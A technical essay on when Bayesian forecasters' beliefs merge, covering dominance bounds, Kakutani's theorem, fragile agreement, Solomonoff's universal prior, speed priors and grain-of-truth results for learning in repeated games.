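where the sum runs over the possible next observations a. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. It is never negative, because ln u is at most u − 1 for every positive u. Applying this to u = L(a | x)/H(a | x) gives −D(x) ≤ Σ L(a | x) − Σ H(a | x), which is at most zero. The expected values of D(x) therefore form an endless series of non-negative terms whose sum is at most ln(1/c), so the terms must go to zero.

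In the coin example, the bound is about 1.50 nats. The human expects the learner's excess loss to equal this bound in the long run, because H(x)/L(x) converges to 4.5 with H-probability one. The first toss contributes only 0.005 nats of the expected loss. The learner's actual excess loss is 0.81 nats after 6 heads in 10 tosses and 1.42 nats after 60 heads in 100.

A limit on log loss also limits the gaps between forecasts. Pinsker's inequality, which Huttegger and colleagues use to relate measures of distance, bounds the square of the total variation distance by half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The human therefore expects the squared gaps between the two parties' next-toss forecasts to sum to at most 0.75, and so expects the forecasts to differ by more than 0.1 on at most 75 tosses, out of infinitely many.

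Leike derives similar limits on wrong calls for observations with two possible outcomes. If the human's forecasts always stay at least ε away from one half, then the learner's expected number of extra wrong calls under H is at most ln(1/c)/ε. With c = 2/9 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 15. If the human is certain of the whole sequence and is right, the learner can make at most log₂(1/c) wrong calls, because each one means the learner gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so L(x) at least halves, and L(x) never falls below c. For c = 1/1000, the limit is nine wrong calls.

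Dominance is sufficient but not necessary for a finite total expected loss. In Leike's earlier example, where the human gives heads 2/3 until the first tails and the learner treats the coin as fair throughout, no positive c satisfies dominance, yet the human expects the learner to lose only 0.17 nats in total. Huttegger and colleagues treat a finite total as a separate condition that implies absolute continuity.

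The ln(1/c) bound holds in expectation under H, but if the true rate is 0.8, the human loses more than the learner. The bound also becomes less useful as c gets smaller, and c can be extremely small for a universal prior.

The bound limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs, so it gives no rate for d_n. Vovk observes that all the results he knows about forecasts of the whole future are asymptotic, while results about the next observation can hold for small samples. Dominance alone cannot close this gap. Suppose the learner puts half its weight on H and half on a rival hypothesis that matches H for the first million tosses and then predicts tails forever. The dominance constant is 1/2, so the total excess loss cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The two parties' next-toss forecasts are identical for each of the first million tosses, yet d_n stays at one half throughout.

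## Conditions under which beliefs stay apart

So far, the human's reason to expect strong merging has been that H ≪ L. The second coin example showed that it is not enough for neither party to rule out any finite history. Two parties can meet this weaker condition and still both be certain that they will never merge.

### Two coins that allow every history

Suppose the human is certain that a coin lands heads one third of the time, and the learner is certain that it lands heads two thirds of the time. A history with h heads and t tails has probability (1/3)^h · (2/3)^t under H and (2/3)^h · (1/3)^t under L. Both numbers are positive, so H and L are *locally* absolutely continuous with respect to each other, meaning that every finite history with probability zero under one also has probability zero under the other. But the human is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 1/3,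 and the learner gives that event probability zero. Zaffora Blando calls two such measures orthogonal. The human's and the learner's forecasts of the next toss always differ by 1/3, and d_n is always 1.

No single history is possible for one party and impossible for the other, but some large groups of histories are almost certain for one and almost impossible for the other. The human gives a probability of 0.9996 to tails outnumbering heads in the first 100 tosses, and the learner gives it 0.0002. With longer records, these probabilities approach 1 and 0. Absolute continuity over the whole future rules this out. As Zaffora Blando notes, it is equivalent to requiring that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any event with L-probability below δ has H-probability below ε. In the running example, δ = 2ε/9 works, because H never gives an event more than 4.5 times the probability that L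 gives it.

Ruling out a finite history is a different and sometimes milder failure. In an example adapted from Zaffora Blando, the human is certain that the first two tosses won't be heads then tails, the learner is certain that they won't be tails then heads, and both treat all later tosses as fair. If the first two tosses match, their forecasts are identical from then on. If the tosses don't match, one party has seen the outcome it ruled out and can no longer update by conditioning.

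### Small differences that never stop

The forecasters with rates of 1/3 and 2/3 disagree by a lot on every toss. Much smaller disagreements can also keep d_n at 1, and a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948 says exactly when. QuantEcon presents it for two forecasters who both treat the observations as independent and never rule out an outcome that the other allows. Let H_m(a) and L_m(a) be the probabilities they give to outcome a on the m-th observation. The affinity of the two forecasts is

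ρ_m = Σ √(H_m(a) · L_m(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is 1 if the forecasts are identical and smaller the more they differ. Kakutani proved that if the product of all the affinities is positive, H and L are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so both parties are certain of merging. If the product is zero, H and L are orthogonal and d_n is 1 forever. Nothing in between can happen.

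The proof again uses the ratio Z_n = H(x)/L(x). The expected value of √Z_n under L is the sum of √(H(x) · L(x)) over all histories of length n, which independence turns into the product of the first n affinities. If the product goes to zero, Z_n converges to 0 with L-probability one, so L gives probability zero to a set of sequences that has probability one under H. If the product has a positive limit, the limit of Z_n has expected value 1 under L and is the density of H with respect to L.

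The product is positive exactly when the shortfalls 1 − ρ_m have a finite sum. Suppose the human thinks every toss is fair, while the learner gives heads a probability of ½ + g_m on the m-th toss. For small gaps the shortfall is about g_m²/2, so the result depends on whether the squared gaps have a finite sum, as it did for the noisy measurements in the previous section. The forecasts therefore merge if g_m is 0.1/m, but d_n stays at 1 if g_m is 0.1/√m.

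No one could notice this disagreement in practice. After 10,000 tosses, the two forecasts of the next toss differ by 0.001. The parties' probabilities for any event decided by the first million tosses differ by at most about 0.3. The product of the affinities falls to one half only after about 10^60 tosses.

The result that merging has probability either 0 or 1 depends on both forecasters treating the tosses as independent. They then learn nothing from the tosses, so both can calculate d_n in advance. When a prior mixes several hypotheses, as the learner's does in the running example, it can give merging a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

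### How much agreement merging requires

Pomatto and colleagues prove that Kalai and Lehrer's converse, that strong merging requires absolute continuity, holds even without countable additivity for any L that gives every finite history a positive probability. With countable additivity, the proof is the earlier argument about the event S with H and L exchanged. If H ≪ L fails, some event has probability zero under L but positive probability under H, and d_n goes to 1 if that event occurs. The human therefore can't be certain of merging.

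The weaker kinds of merging don't require absolute continuity. Lehrer and Smorodinsky show, for instance, that almost weak merging occurs whenever the learner's prior is "diffused around" the human's, in their sense of the term.

Miller and Sanchirico (1997) conclude in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that two priors almost never satisfy even the weaker conditions. They describe a prior as a list of forecasts of the next observation, one for each finite history, and draw priors at random by drawing these lists. With probability one, two priors drawn this way have no chance of merging even weakly, and each gives probability one to some event to which the other gives probability zero. In one of their examples, every forecast of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen independently with equal chances. After any history, the forecasts of two such priors have an even chance of differing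 by 1/3, so they almost surely differ by that much infinitely often.

Miller and Sanchirico allow many ways of drawing priors, but all of them keep the population's forecasts spread out as the record grows. On every sequence, either the forecasts never pile up around a single value, or their variance stays above some positive level while forecasts at distant times become nearly independent. People who learn from frequencies don't meet these conditions. If a population is split between QuantEcon's two Beta priors, for example, its members' forecasts converge on every sequence. The theorem is about arbitrary priors, and people with most such priors find no pattern in anything. It still refutes the idea that consistent probabilities and Bayes' rule are enough for agreement. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that theories of learning need "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs", preferably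 from experiments on how people learn.

### When the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is about forecasts of observations, but people often use observations to learn about something else. An economist, for example, reads estimates of a policy's effect to learn what the policy does, not to predict the next estimate. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that two people can come to agree about every future observation and still disagree about what to conclude from them.

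In the simplest version of their model, the world is in state A or state B, and nobody observes which. Both parties see an endless series of signals, each either a or b. In the standard treatment, everyone knows how often the signals match the state, say 70 percent of the time. If about 70 percent of the signals are a in the long run, the state is A. If about 30 percent are, the state is B. Both parties therefore learn the state and agree.

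Acemoglu and colleagues point out that under this treatment, if 60 percent of the signals are a, both parties become certain of state A even though each gives that frequency probability zero in either state. Similarly, the human watching the second coin became certain of 0.6 because 0.5 fitted even worse.

They therefore let each party be unsure how often signals match the state, with some probability density on every frequency. Let π_A and π_B be a party's prior probabilities for the two states, and let f_A(r) and f_B(r) be its densities, in each state, for the long-run frequency of a being r. Once the frequency has settled at r, the party's probability for state A is

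1 / (1 + (π_B/π_A) · (f_B(r)/f_A(r))).

More signals can't change this number, because the long-run frequency is all that they reveal about the state.

In one of their examples, the human starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A and is 99 percent sure that signals match the state at a rate within 0.025 of 0.7. The human assigns the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the signals carry no information about the state, in which case every frequency is equally likely. The learner starts with a probability of 2/3 for state A and has the same beliefs about the signals, except with 0.8 in place of 0.7.

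| Long-run frequency of a | Human's probability of A | Learner's probability of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.666 |
| 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.332 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.332 |

The gap between their beliefs is at least 0.332 for every possible signal frequency. At frequencies near 0.7 or 0.3, the human learns the state while the learner concludes the signals are uninformative and keeps its prior. Near 0.8 or 0.2, the reverse happens. Before seeing any signals, each party is about 99 percent sure that it will learn the state and about as sure that the other will not. The gap won't fall below about a third however small the remaining 1 percent is and however close the two favoured rates are, as long as the parties are correspondingly more precise about those rates when they are closer.

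H's and L's forecasts of the signals merge. Both give positive density to every long-run frequency, and in this example each dominates the other with a constant of about 0.0008. Two parties can therefore disagree permanently about a state that no one observes even when each dominates the other, and the same is true of hypotheses about values that no observation can distinguish.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model there is some vanishingly small amount of uncertainty that produces substantial disagreement, though they don't claim that every kind of small uncertainty does so. In their main class of examples, the outcome depends on how quickly a party's probability density falls away from the frequency it favours. Agreement is fragile if the density falls off polynomially, as with a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as fast as a normal distribution. They also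 show that with little enough uncertainty, the parties' beliefs come very close and stay close for a long time before separating, because only a long record contains the fine detail that the parties interpret differently. So two people who agree after a long record may still disagree later.

Additional a signals can count against state A. In the paper's example, a university president is told that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Two more papers in that journal would help a candidate for promotion, but two thousand more would make the president doubt the description of the journal.

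### Different models, different data, uncertain evidence

The parties discussed so far have conditioned on everything they see. Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, study people who deliberately use simplified models and ignore whatever their models leave out. Each person sees some of the variables in their own model. They all announce their probabilities for some event, revise them, and announce again. Each person's probabilities match the true frequencies, given the variables that person considers relevant.

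In one of their examples, four variables each equal 0 or 1, and the event is that at least two of them equal 1. The first two variables match with probability 3/4, as do the last two, and the two pairs are independent. The learner's model contains all four variables, and the human's contains only the last two. The learner sees the second and third variables, and the human sees the fourth. Suppose the first two variables are 1 and the last two are 0, so the event has occurred. After the announcements, the human has worked out that the third variable is 0 and settles on a probability of 3/8, while the learner settles on 3/4. The learner's announcements also contain information about the second variable, but that variable is irrelevant in the human's model, so further announcements don't change either probability.

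Mailath and Samuelson show that people with different models will often end with different beliefs, though one will never be certain an event will happen while the other is certain it won't. Averaging their beliefs doesn't necessarily help. In one of their examples, two people settle on 1/2 and 9/16 when their combined information, properly used, would give 7/8. Beliefs end up close if the models' predictions are strongly correlated or the models have enough in common. They cite a study of 75 professional forecasters of US inflation who seemed to update like Bayesians but with different models, and who mostly kept their models and continued to disagree.

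Two parties with identical priors can disagree if they see different data. If the learner sees each toss of a fair coin an hour before the human does, the learner knows the result while the human still gives heads a probability of one half. Aumann's theorem rules out such disagreement once their probabilities are common knowledge, and John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that announcing probabilities back and forth leads to agreement. Neither Aumann's theorem nor the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers a learner that has a broader prior than the human and also sees more data.

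Agreement in Aumann's sense can also leave information unused. Suppose two people each see the result of a different fair coin flip and estimate the probability that the results match. Each says one half and learns nothing from hearing the other's answer. They agree, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw.

Finally, the evidence may be uncertain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on such evidence. If a glimpse of the coin in poor light leaves someone 80 percent sure that it landed heads, their new probability for any event A should be 0.8 · P(A | heads) + 0.2 · P(A | tails). Nielsen and Stewart point out that this rule can't prevent the disagreements that ordinary conditioning allows, because conditioning is the special case where the evidence is certain. They add that disagreement can persist even when all the evidence is uncertain,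 and cite 2015 work by Simon Huttegger that gives conditions under which beliefs merge under Jeffrey's rule and a class of cases in which they don't.

When evidence is uncertain, it isn't clear what sharing it means. It could mean that the glimpse multiplies each party's odds on heads by the same factor. In the running example, the human starts at 0.55 and the learner at 0.5, so a factor of four leaves the human 83 percent sure of heads and the learner 80 percent. It could also mean that both end up 80 percent sure, but then the glimpse must multiply the human's odds by less than four.

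### Does the theorem assume the agreement it explains?

Earman and Belot object that the theorem assumes much of the agreement it is supposed to explain. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996), Miller and Sanchirico go further and argue that assuming absolute continuity "is in fact the same as assuming merging". The converse theorem supports them, since H ≪ L holds exactly when the human is certain of strong merging with the learner.

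The premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion, so the equivalence alone doesn't make the theorem useless. The theorem is useful if one can check its premise without first observing the agreement. With coin-like evidence, one can do this by comparing two priors over the coin's rate, and a learner built by mixing H with other hypotheses satisfies H ≪ L by construction. Both methods require someone to write the priors down, which no one can do for two actual scientists. The main reason to think their priors are compatible is that they tend to agree. The objection therefore succeeds against the theorem as an explanation of scientific consensus, but not against its use for learners whose priors are known.

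Belot's charge of arrogance is about how certain a Bayesian is of success. In the running example, the human gives probability one to the frequency of heads settling down. But by a topological standard of size, which doesn't depend on anyone's prior, the set of sequences whose frequency settles down is negligible, or "meagre". Any finite history has continuations that move the frequency far from its current value, and on a topologically typical sequence this happens again and again. One can reply that topological size is no guide to what a coin will do. Pomatto and colleagues also prove that if one gives up countable additivity, there is a prior that gives every meagre set probability zero and still merges with every prior absolutely continuous with respect to it. So merging does not require a prior that Belot would call arrogant in this sense.

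Shared evidence can also move rational people further apart, as the earlier example of a coin and an unrelated claim showed. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts forecast an election with four candidates. The first two candidates belong to one party and the last two to another. The first expert gives the candidates probabilities of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4 of winning the election, and the second gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. Both then learn that the first and third candidates have won their parties' primaries. The first expert's probability that the first party wins the election falls from 5/12 to 1/3, because this expert thinks the party nominated its weaker candidate. The second expert's rises from 7/12 to 2/3, because this expert thinks the party nominated its stronger one. In general, the same evidence moves two people further apart on a claim when the person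 who already thought the claim likelier considers the evidence more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the other person considers it less probable.

Learning who won the election would end the disagreement. The total variation distance between the experts' beliefs is 1/3 both before and after the primaries, even though they disagree more afterward about which party will win.

Nielsen and Stewart connect such cases to a 1979 experiment in which people with opposing views on whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies and became more convinced of their original views. Two psychologists wrote in 1982 that this behaviour contrasts with any imaginable normative strategy for using new evidence. The election example shows that this claim is too strong, because correct conditioning can have the same effect. The example doesn't show that the participants'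 priors justified their reactions.

Zaffora Blando explains the compatibility condition in terms of algorithmic randomness. Suppose H and L are both computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of any finite history to any desired accuracy. A sequence is algorithmically random relative to H if it passes every computable test in some class of statistical tests based on H. For a coin with a rate of 1/3, for instance, the frequency of heads in such a sequence must settle at 1/3. If every sequence that is random relative to H is also random relative to L, then H ≪ L, and the human can be certain of merging. On this reading, the two parties need to agree about which large-scale regularities the data might show.

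The argument for Martin-Löf randomness, the best-known definition of randomness, starts by assuming that H ≪ L fails. Some event then has probability zero under L but more than q under H, for some q > 0. For each n, a program can find a finite list of histories whose total probability is below 2^−n under L but above q under H. Any sequence that begins with histories from infinitely many of these lists fails a test based on L, so it is not random relative to L. But together these sequences have probability at least q under H, so some of them are random relative to H.

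The forecasters have to agree about which sequences are random, and using the same definition of randomness doesn't ensure that they will. Those with rates of 1/3 and 2/3 could both use Martin-Löf's definition, and no sequence would be random for both. Under every definition that guarantees merging in Zaffora Blando's results, this agreement is at least as demanding as absolute continuity, so the result doesn't answer the charge of circularity by assuming less. It gives the assumption a meaning that two people could discuss, but it doesn't show that rational people must share it.

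Weak 1-randomness is the only definition Zaffora Blando considers under which two parties can agree about which sequences are random and still not merge strongly. It is so permissive that a random sequence of fair coin tosses need not come up heads half the time in the long run, so agreeing about which sequences are random commits the parties to too little to guarantee strong merging.

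## Universal priors and what it takes to dominate a human

The coin example built the human's two rates into the learner, but nobody can write down an actual person's prior to do the same. The alternative is a prior so broad that it contains the person's beliefs anyway. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that it can handle any problem of inductive inference.

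### How the universal prior works

Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it an endless string of random bits in place of a program. The computer reads the bits in order and prints a sequence of its own, never erasing anything. The universal prior M gives a history x the probability that this output begins with x. A random string begins with a particular program p, of length ℓ(p) bits, with probability 2^−ℓ(p), so

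M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, each cut off as soon as the computer has printed x. Short programs contribute most, in line with Ockham's preference for simple explanations. Leike notes that M also follows Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, since every program that prints x contributes something.

M dominates every computable measure. If H is computable, some program can turn random bits into a sequence that has exactly the probabilities H gives. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. With probability 2^−K the random input begins with this program, and the computer then uses the remaining bits to draw a sequence from H. Therefore

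M(x) ≥ 2^−K · H(x)

for every history x. The dominance constant can be somewhat larger than 2^−K, because longer programs may also produce H. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, gives the exact version of this argument. M is a mixture of all the processes that such a computer can simulate, and the weight of each process is the probability that random bits happen to spell out a description of it.

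M is not a probability measure, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. These programs contribute to M(x) but not to M(x followed by 0) or M(x followed by 1), so the sum of those two can be less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the sequence stops after x. But the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, as proved above, compares measures on infinite sequences, so M needs normalising first.

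Solomonoff's method rescales the forecast after each history so that the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to 1. This never lowers the probability of any history, so dominance still holds. A second method, which Leike takes from Peter Gács, removes the programs that stop producing output and multiplies what remains by a single constant. Dominance also holds under this method, because a program that draws an endless sequence from H never stops producing output. From here on, a universal learner is one whose prior L is M normalised in this second way.

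### A human who takes a thousand bits to describe

Suppose a human's beliefs about some stream of binary observations take 1,000 bits to specify, about as much as a short text message. The dominance constant c is then at least about 2^−1000, or roughly 10^−301. A real person's beliefs would surely take far more bits.

By the ln(1/c) bound, the learner's total excess loss is at most about 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, regardless of the number of observations. Over a million observations, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per observation. By Pinsker's inequality, the human expects their forecasts of the next observation to differ by more than 0.1 at most about 34,700 times. If the human correctly predicts the whole sequence with certainty, the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions.

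All 1,000 errors could come at the start, so the bound does not limit errors in the first thousand observations. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m observations.

The same constant gives the learner almost no assurance of agreement, because it guarantees only that the learner's prior probability of merging is at least c, which is 10^−301. The loss bound depends on the logarithm of c, while the bound on merging depends on c itself, so each extra bit in the description of the human's beliefs adds at most one bit to the learner's loss but halves the guaranteed probability of merging.

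The learner's actual probability of merging may be much higher, because the two also merge if the observations come from a simpler process that the human allows for. If H gives some weight, however small, to the coin being fair, and a 50-bit program produces fair tosses, then the learner's probability of merging is at least 2^−50, or about one in 10^15, however elaborate the rest of H is. In general it is at least 2^−k, where k is the length of the shortest program for any process absolutely continuous with respect to H. The learner's probability of merging therefore depends less on the length of the human's description than on which simple processes the human rules out.

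Merging with a universal learner can also be extremely slow. Leike observes that even on a computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next observation approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. For every hypothesis, M also contains variants that match it up to some point and then depart from it. A variant that departs at observation 10^100 takes only a few dozen extra bits to specify, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight until then. The total loss can still be small, because the variants add very little loss to any one forecast.

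### Why universal learners agree and a human may not

Different universal computers give different versions of M, but each can run another's programs after reading an interpreter. If the interpreters are 500 bits long, each version of M gives every history at least 2^−500 times the probability that the other gives it. Two universal learners thus dominate each other, and Neth concludes that each is certain their beliefs will merge. Normalising by a single constant preserves this mutual dominance. Solomonoff's normalisation less obviously preserves it, because the scaling factor varies with the history.

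A computable human cannot dominate a universal learner. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One such sequence always continues with whichever of two possible observations the human considers less likely, or with either one if the human's forecasts are even. The human never gives the next observation a probability above one half, so the probability of the whole infinite sequence is zero. Yet a program can print the sequence, because it can calculate the human's forecasts.

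The human in the coin example always considers heads slightly more likely than tails, so this sequence is tails forever. After 1,000 tails in a row, the human is sure that the coin is fair, gives tails a probability of one half on the next toss, and has lost 1,001 bits. If a 30-bit program prints tails forever, a universal learner loses at most 30 bits on the whole sequence. Its probability for tails approaches 1, so its forecasts and the human's do not merge even weakly.

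The same thing can happen to a human with much richer beliefs. A program for the human's diagonal sequence needs only the program for H and a short instruction to output the opposite of what H predicts. For our thousand-bit human, a universal learner loses little more than 1,000 bits in total on that sequence, while the human loses at least one bit per observation. The learner also gives the sequence a positive probability from the start, so it can never be certain that its beliefs will merge with those of a computable human. All universal learners would come to agree with one another on this sequence, but not with the human.

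### Are a person's beliefs a computable measure?

These results assume that a human has a single coherent prior and that a program could compute it. Neth cites two standard arguments for coherence: people whose probabilities break the rules of probability will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money, and some coherent set of probabilities would be more accurate than theirs no matter what happened. These arguments give people reasons to be coherent, but they don't show that anyone is.

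For forecasts of the next observation, however, the assumption is weak. Suppose a person can state, after any history, probabilities for the next observation that add up to 1. Multiplying these forecasts together gives a probability for every finite history, and those probabilities define a measure H. This H describes how the person actually forecasts, including any changes of mind. Someone who says a coin's rate of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6, but would abandon both rates after seeing 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, has a broader H than those two hypotheses suggest and may well end up agreeing with the learner. But H may not match what the person says about the distant future, so a learner that keeps up with the person's forecasts by dominating H need not come to share their stated opinions about the long run.

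Neth finds it plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. If so, M dominates a human's beliefs, and Putnam's construction applies to them.

Some agreement may survive even when the universal prior M does not dominate the human's beliefs. In an example from Leike, a coin's true rate of heads is an uncomputable number. A human who believes exactly this is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will equal that number, while M gives this event probability zero, so the universal learner does not merge strongly with the human. It still achieves almost weak merging, because M includes every rational rate, and some of these are arbitrarily close to the uncomputable one.

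### How much depends on the choice of computer

The figure of 1,000 bits depends on the choice of universal computer. On a computer with the human's beliefs built in as a single instruction, K might be only a few bits. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the measure, but Leike warns that this constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every computer.

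Neth illustrates the problem with a string of ten zeros. In most programming languages, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones forever". In a language with different basic operations, the second can be shorter, and a universal learner based on that language may expect a one next. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in the 1950s with the invented colour "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and whether "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which colour word is basic in the language.

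A learner with a universal prior can be arbitrarily slow to abandon a false hypothesis. Leike and Hutter use the fact that mixing a universal prior with any computable hypothesis produces another universal prior, provided the original keeps some positive weight. The learner's prior could therefore put all but 2^−1000 of its weight on the hypothesis that a coin is fair. If the coin always landed tails, the learner would keep forecasting tails at about one half for roughly the first thousand tosses, then change its forecast abruptly. This would not violate any of the bounds above.

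The damage is limited to a fixed number of bits for a learner that only predicts, but Leike and Hutter show that it has no such limit for one that acts. They study AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable routine, they construct a universal prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

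Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the punishing environment has ten times the weight of the original prior. Deviating then has an expected reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent sticks to the routine as long as it expects the routine to earn more than 0.1. Evidence cannot correct its belief that deviating is punished, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations while the agent obeys. Two such agents could forecast everything they see equally well and still follow different routines indefinitely, because they disagree about what would happen if they deviated.

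For an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior that makes every action look equally good. The computer that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before any simulated environment receives them, so the agent's choices don't affect the rewards it expects.

### Computable learners

Nobody can build a learner that uses M exactly. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which of the programs still running will eventually print x, and no general method can determine this. A program can approach M(x) from below by adding each program's contribution when it prints x. But forecasts are ratios of these values, so estimates of a forecast can both rise and fall. The estimates converge, but there is no way to know how close they are at any given point.

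Critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of computer and that nobody can calculate it. Defenders reply to the first objection that all versions of M come to agree, and to the second that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that defenders face a dilemma because they can't give both replies. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case at least one of them assigns a probability below one to merging with the other. One could accept only approximations that exclude the same events, but then all of them would rule out some computable sequence in advance, which M was meant to avoid.

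One could reply that an agent's real prior might be M, and that the agent uses the approximation only to report it. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that a physical agent could have such a prior, since everything such an agent does follows from something computable.

The dilemma defeats the claim that computable learners must agree because they all approximate M. It matters less for a learner that only has to dominate a particular human. Any computable mixture that includes H dominates that human, who can therefore be certain of merging with each such learner. By the triangle inequality for total variation distance, the human can also be certain that any two such learners will merge with each other. If the human is wrong, however, the two learners may not merge. Suppose one learner gives equal weight to the human's prior and a coin rate of 0.8, while another gives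 equal weight to the human's prior and a rate of 0.9. If the true rate is 0.8, the first learner settles on 0.8, the second on 0.9 and the human on 0.6.

A speed prior is a computable alternative to M that penalises slow programs. In the version Leike discusses, which Filan and colleagues introduced in 2016, each program p contributes 2^−ℓ(p) divided by the number of steps it takes to print x. With this penalty, the learner can fail to dominate the human, because the ratio L(x)/H(x) can keep falling as the history grows. However, the ratio falls slowly if a program can calculate the human's beliefs quickly. Suppose the human is certain of one sequence, and a 1,000-bit program prints its first n observations in n² steps. The learner's total excess loss is then at most 1,000 + 2·log₂ n bits, or about 1,040 bits after a million observations.

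Filan and colleagues proved a similar result for probabilistic beliefs that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the history's length. Leike concludes that the speed prior merges almost weakly with any such beliefs, so near-term forecasts come to agree at all but a vanishing fraction of times. Human beliefs plausibly meet this condition, because a person can spend only a limited time thinking about each observation.

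### When each must predict the other

So far, neither party has influenced the source of the observations. In a game, each party observes the other's moves, which depend on the other's beliefs. Suppose the human and the learner repeatedly play matching pennies, in which each shows heads or tails and the human wins if the two sides match. If the human always shows the side they think the learner is more likely to show, a learner that can calculate H wins every round by showing the other side, and its moves form the human's diagonal sequence.

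Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if they know their own payoffs, see each other's moves, choose the best response to their beliefs, and give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer called this last condition a "grain of truth", and it implies absolute continuity. Each player's beliefs about future play then merge with the true probabilities, and play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a little by switching strategies.

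The last condition is hard to meet for all players at once. Each player needs a set of strategies to consider, and the best response to uncertainty over that set must also belong to it, or the other players will have given it no probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in the set. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may lie outside the set. A player usually needs more computing power than the strategies it is trying to predict, and two players can't each have more than the other.

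Nachbar proved that for many repeated games no set of strategies can have all four of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every randomising strategy, the set includes a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives at least some fixed probability.
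- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Foster and Young found a different obstacle in a version of matching pennies where a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff. With probability one, no player is ever exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so rational players never randomise. But a player who can predict a deterministic opponent will exploit that opponent, so the players must either fail to predict each other or fail to act rationally on their beliefs.

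Leike and colleagues found the first general solution, using a device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, which may itself use the oracle, will print 1 with a probability above a given number. Circular queries usually lead to contradiction. For example, a program could query which output it is more likely to print and then print the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the given number. For this program, it must answer yes half the time, so the program prints each output with probability one half. The set of strategies that programs can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and the best responses to priors over the set itself. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so a program can approximate them, but there is no way to tell how close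 an approximation is.

Their 2016 paper did not fully prove that this solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) supply the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a strategy in the set that dominates all the others, so players can use it as their prior about one another. In any computable repeated game with known payoffs, players who use this prior and respond optimally eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds eventually choose heads and tails about equally often.

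Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the solution because the set lacks the third property. One strategy in the set asks the oracle about a different program each round and does the opposite of what that program is more likely to do. Every deterministic strategy in the set therefore eventually takes an action to which this strategy gives zero probability. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply to the solution because the set is countable and doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

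These results require Bayesian players to know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first player wins when the coins match, so it wins two rounds in three, but it would win every round if it always showed heads. With dogmatic priors like those for AIXI, neither player ever tries anything else, even though both priors contain a grain of truth. Players approach equilibrium in unknown games if they use Thompson sampling. They pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. This randomness makes them explore enough to correct their priors.

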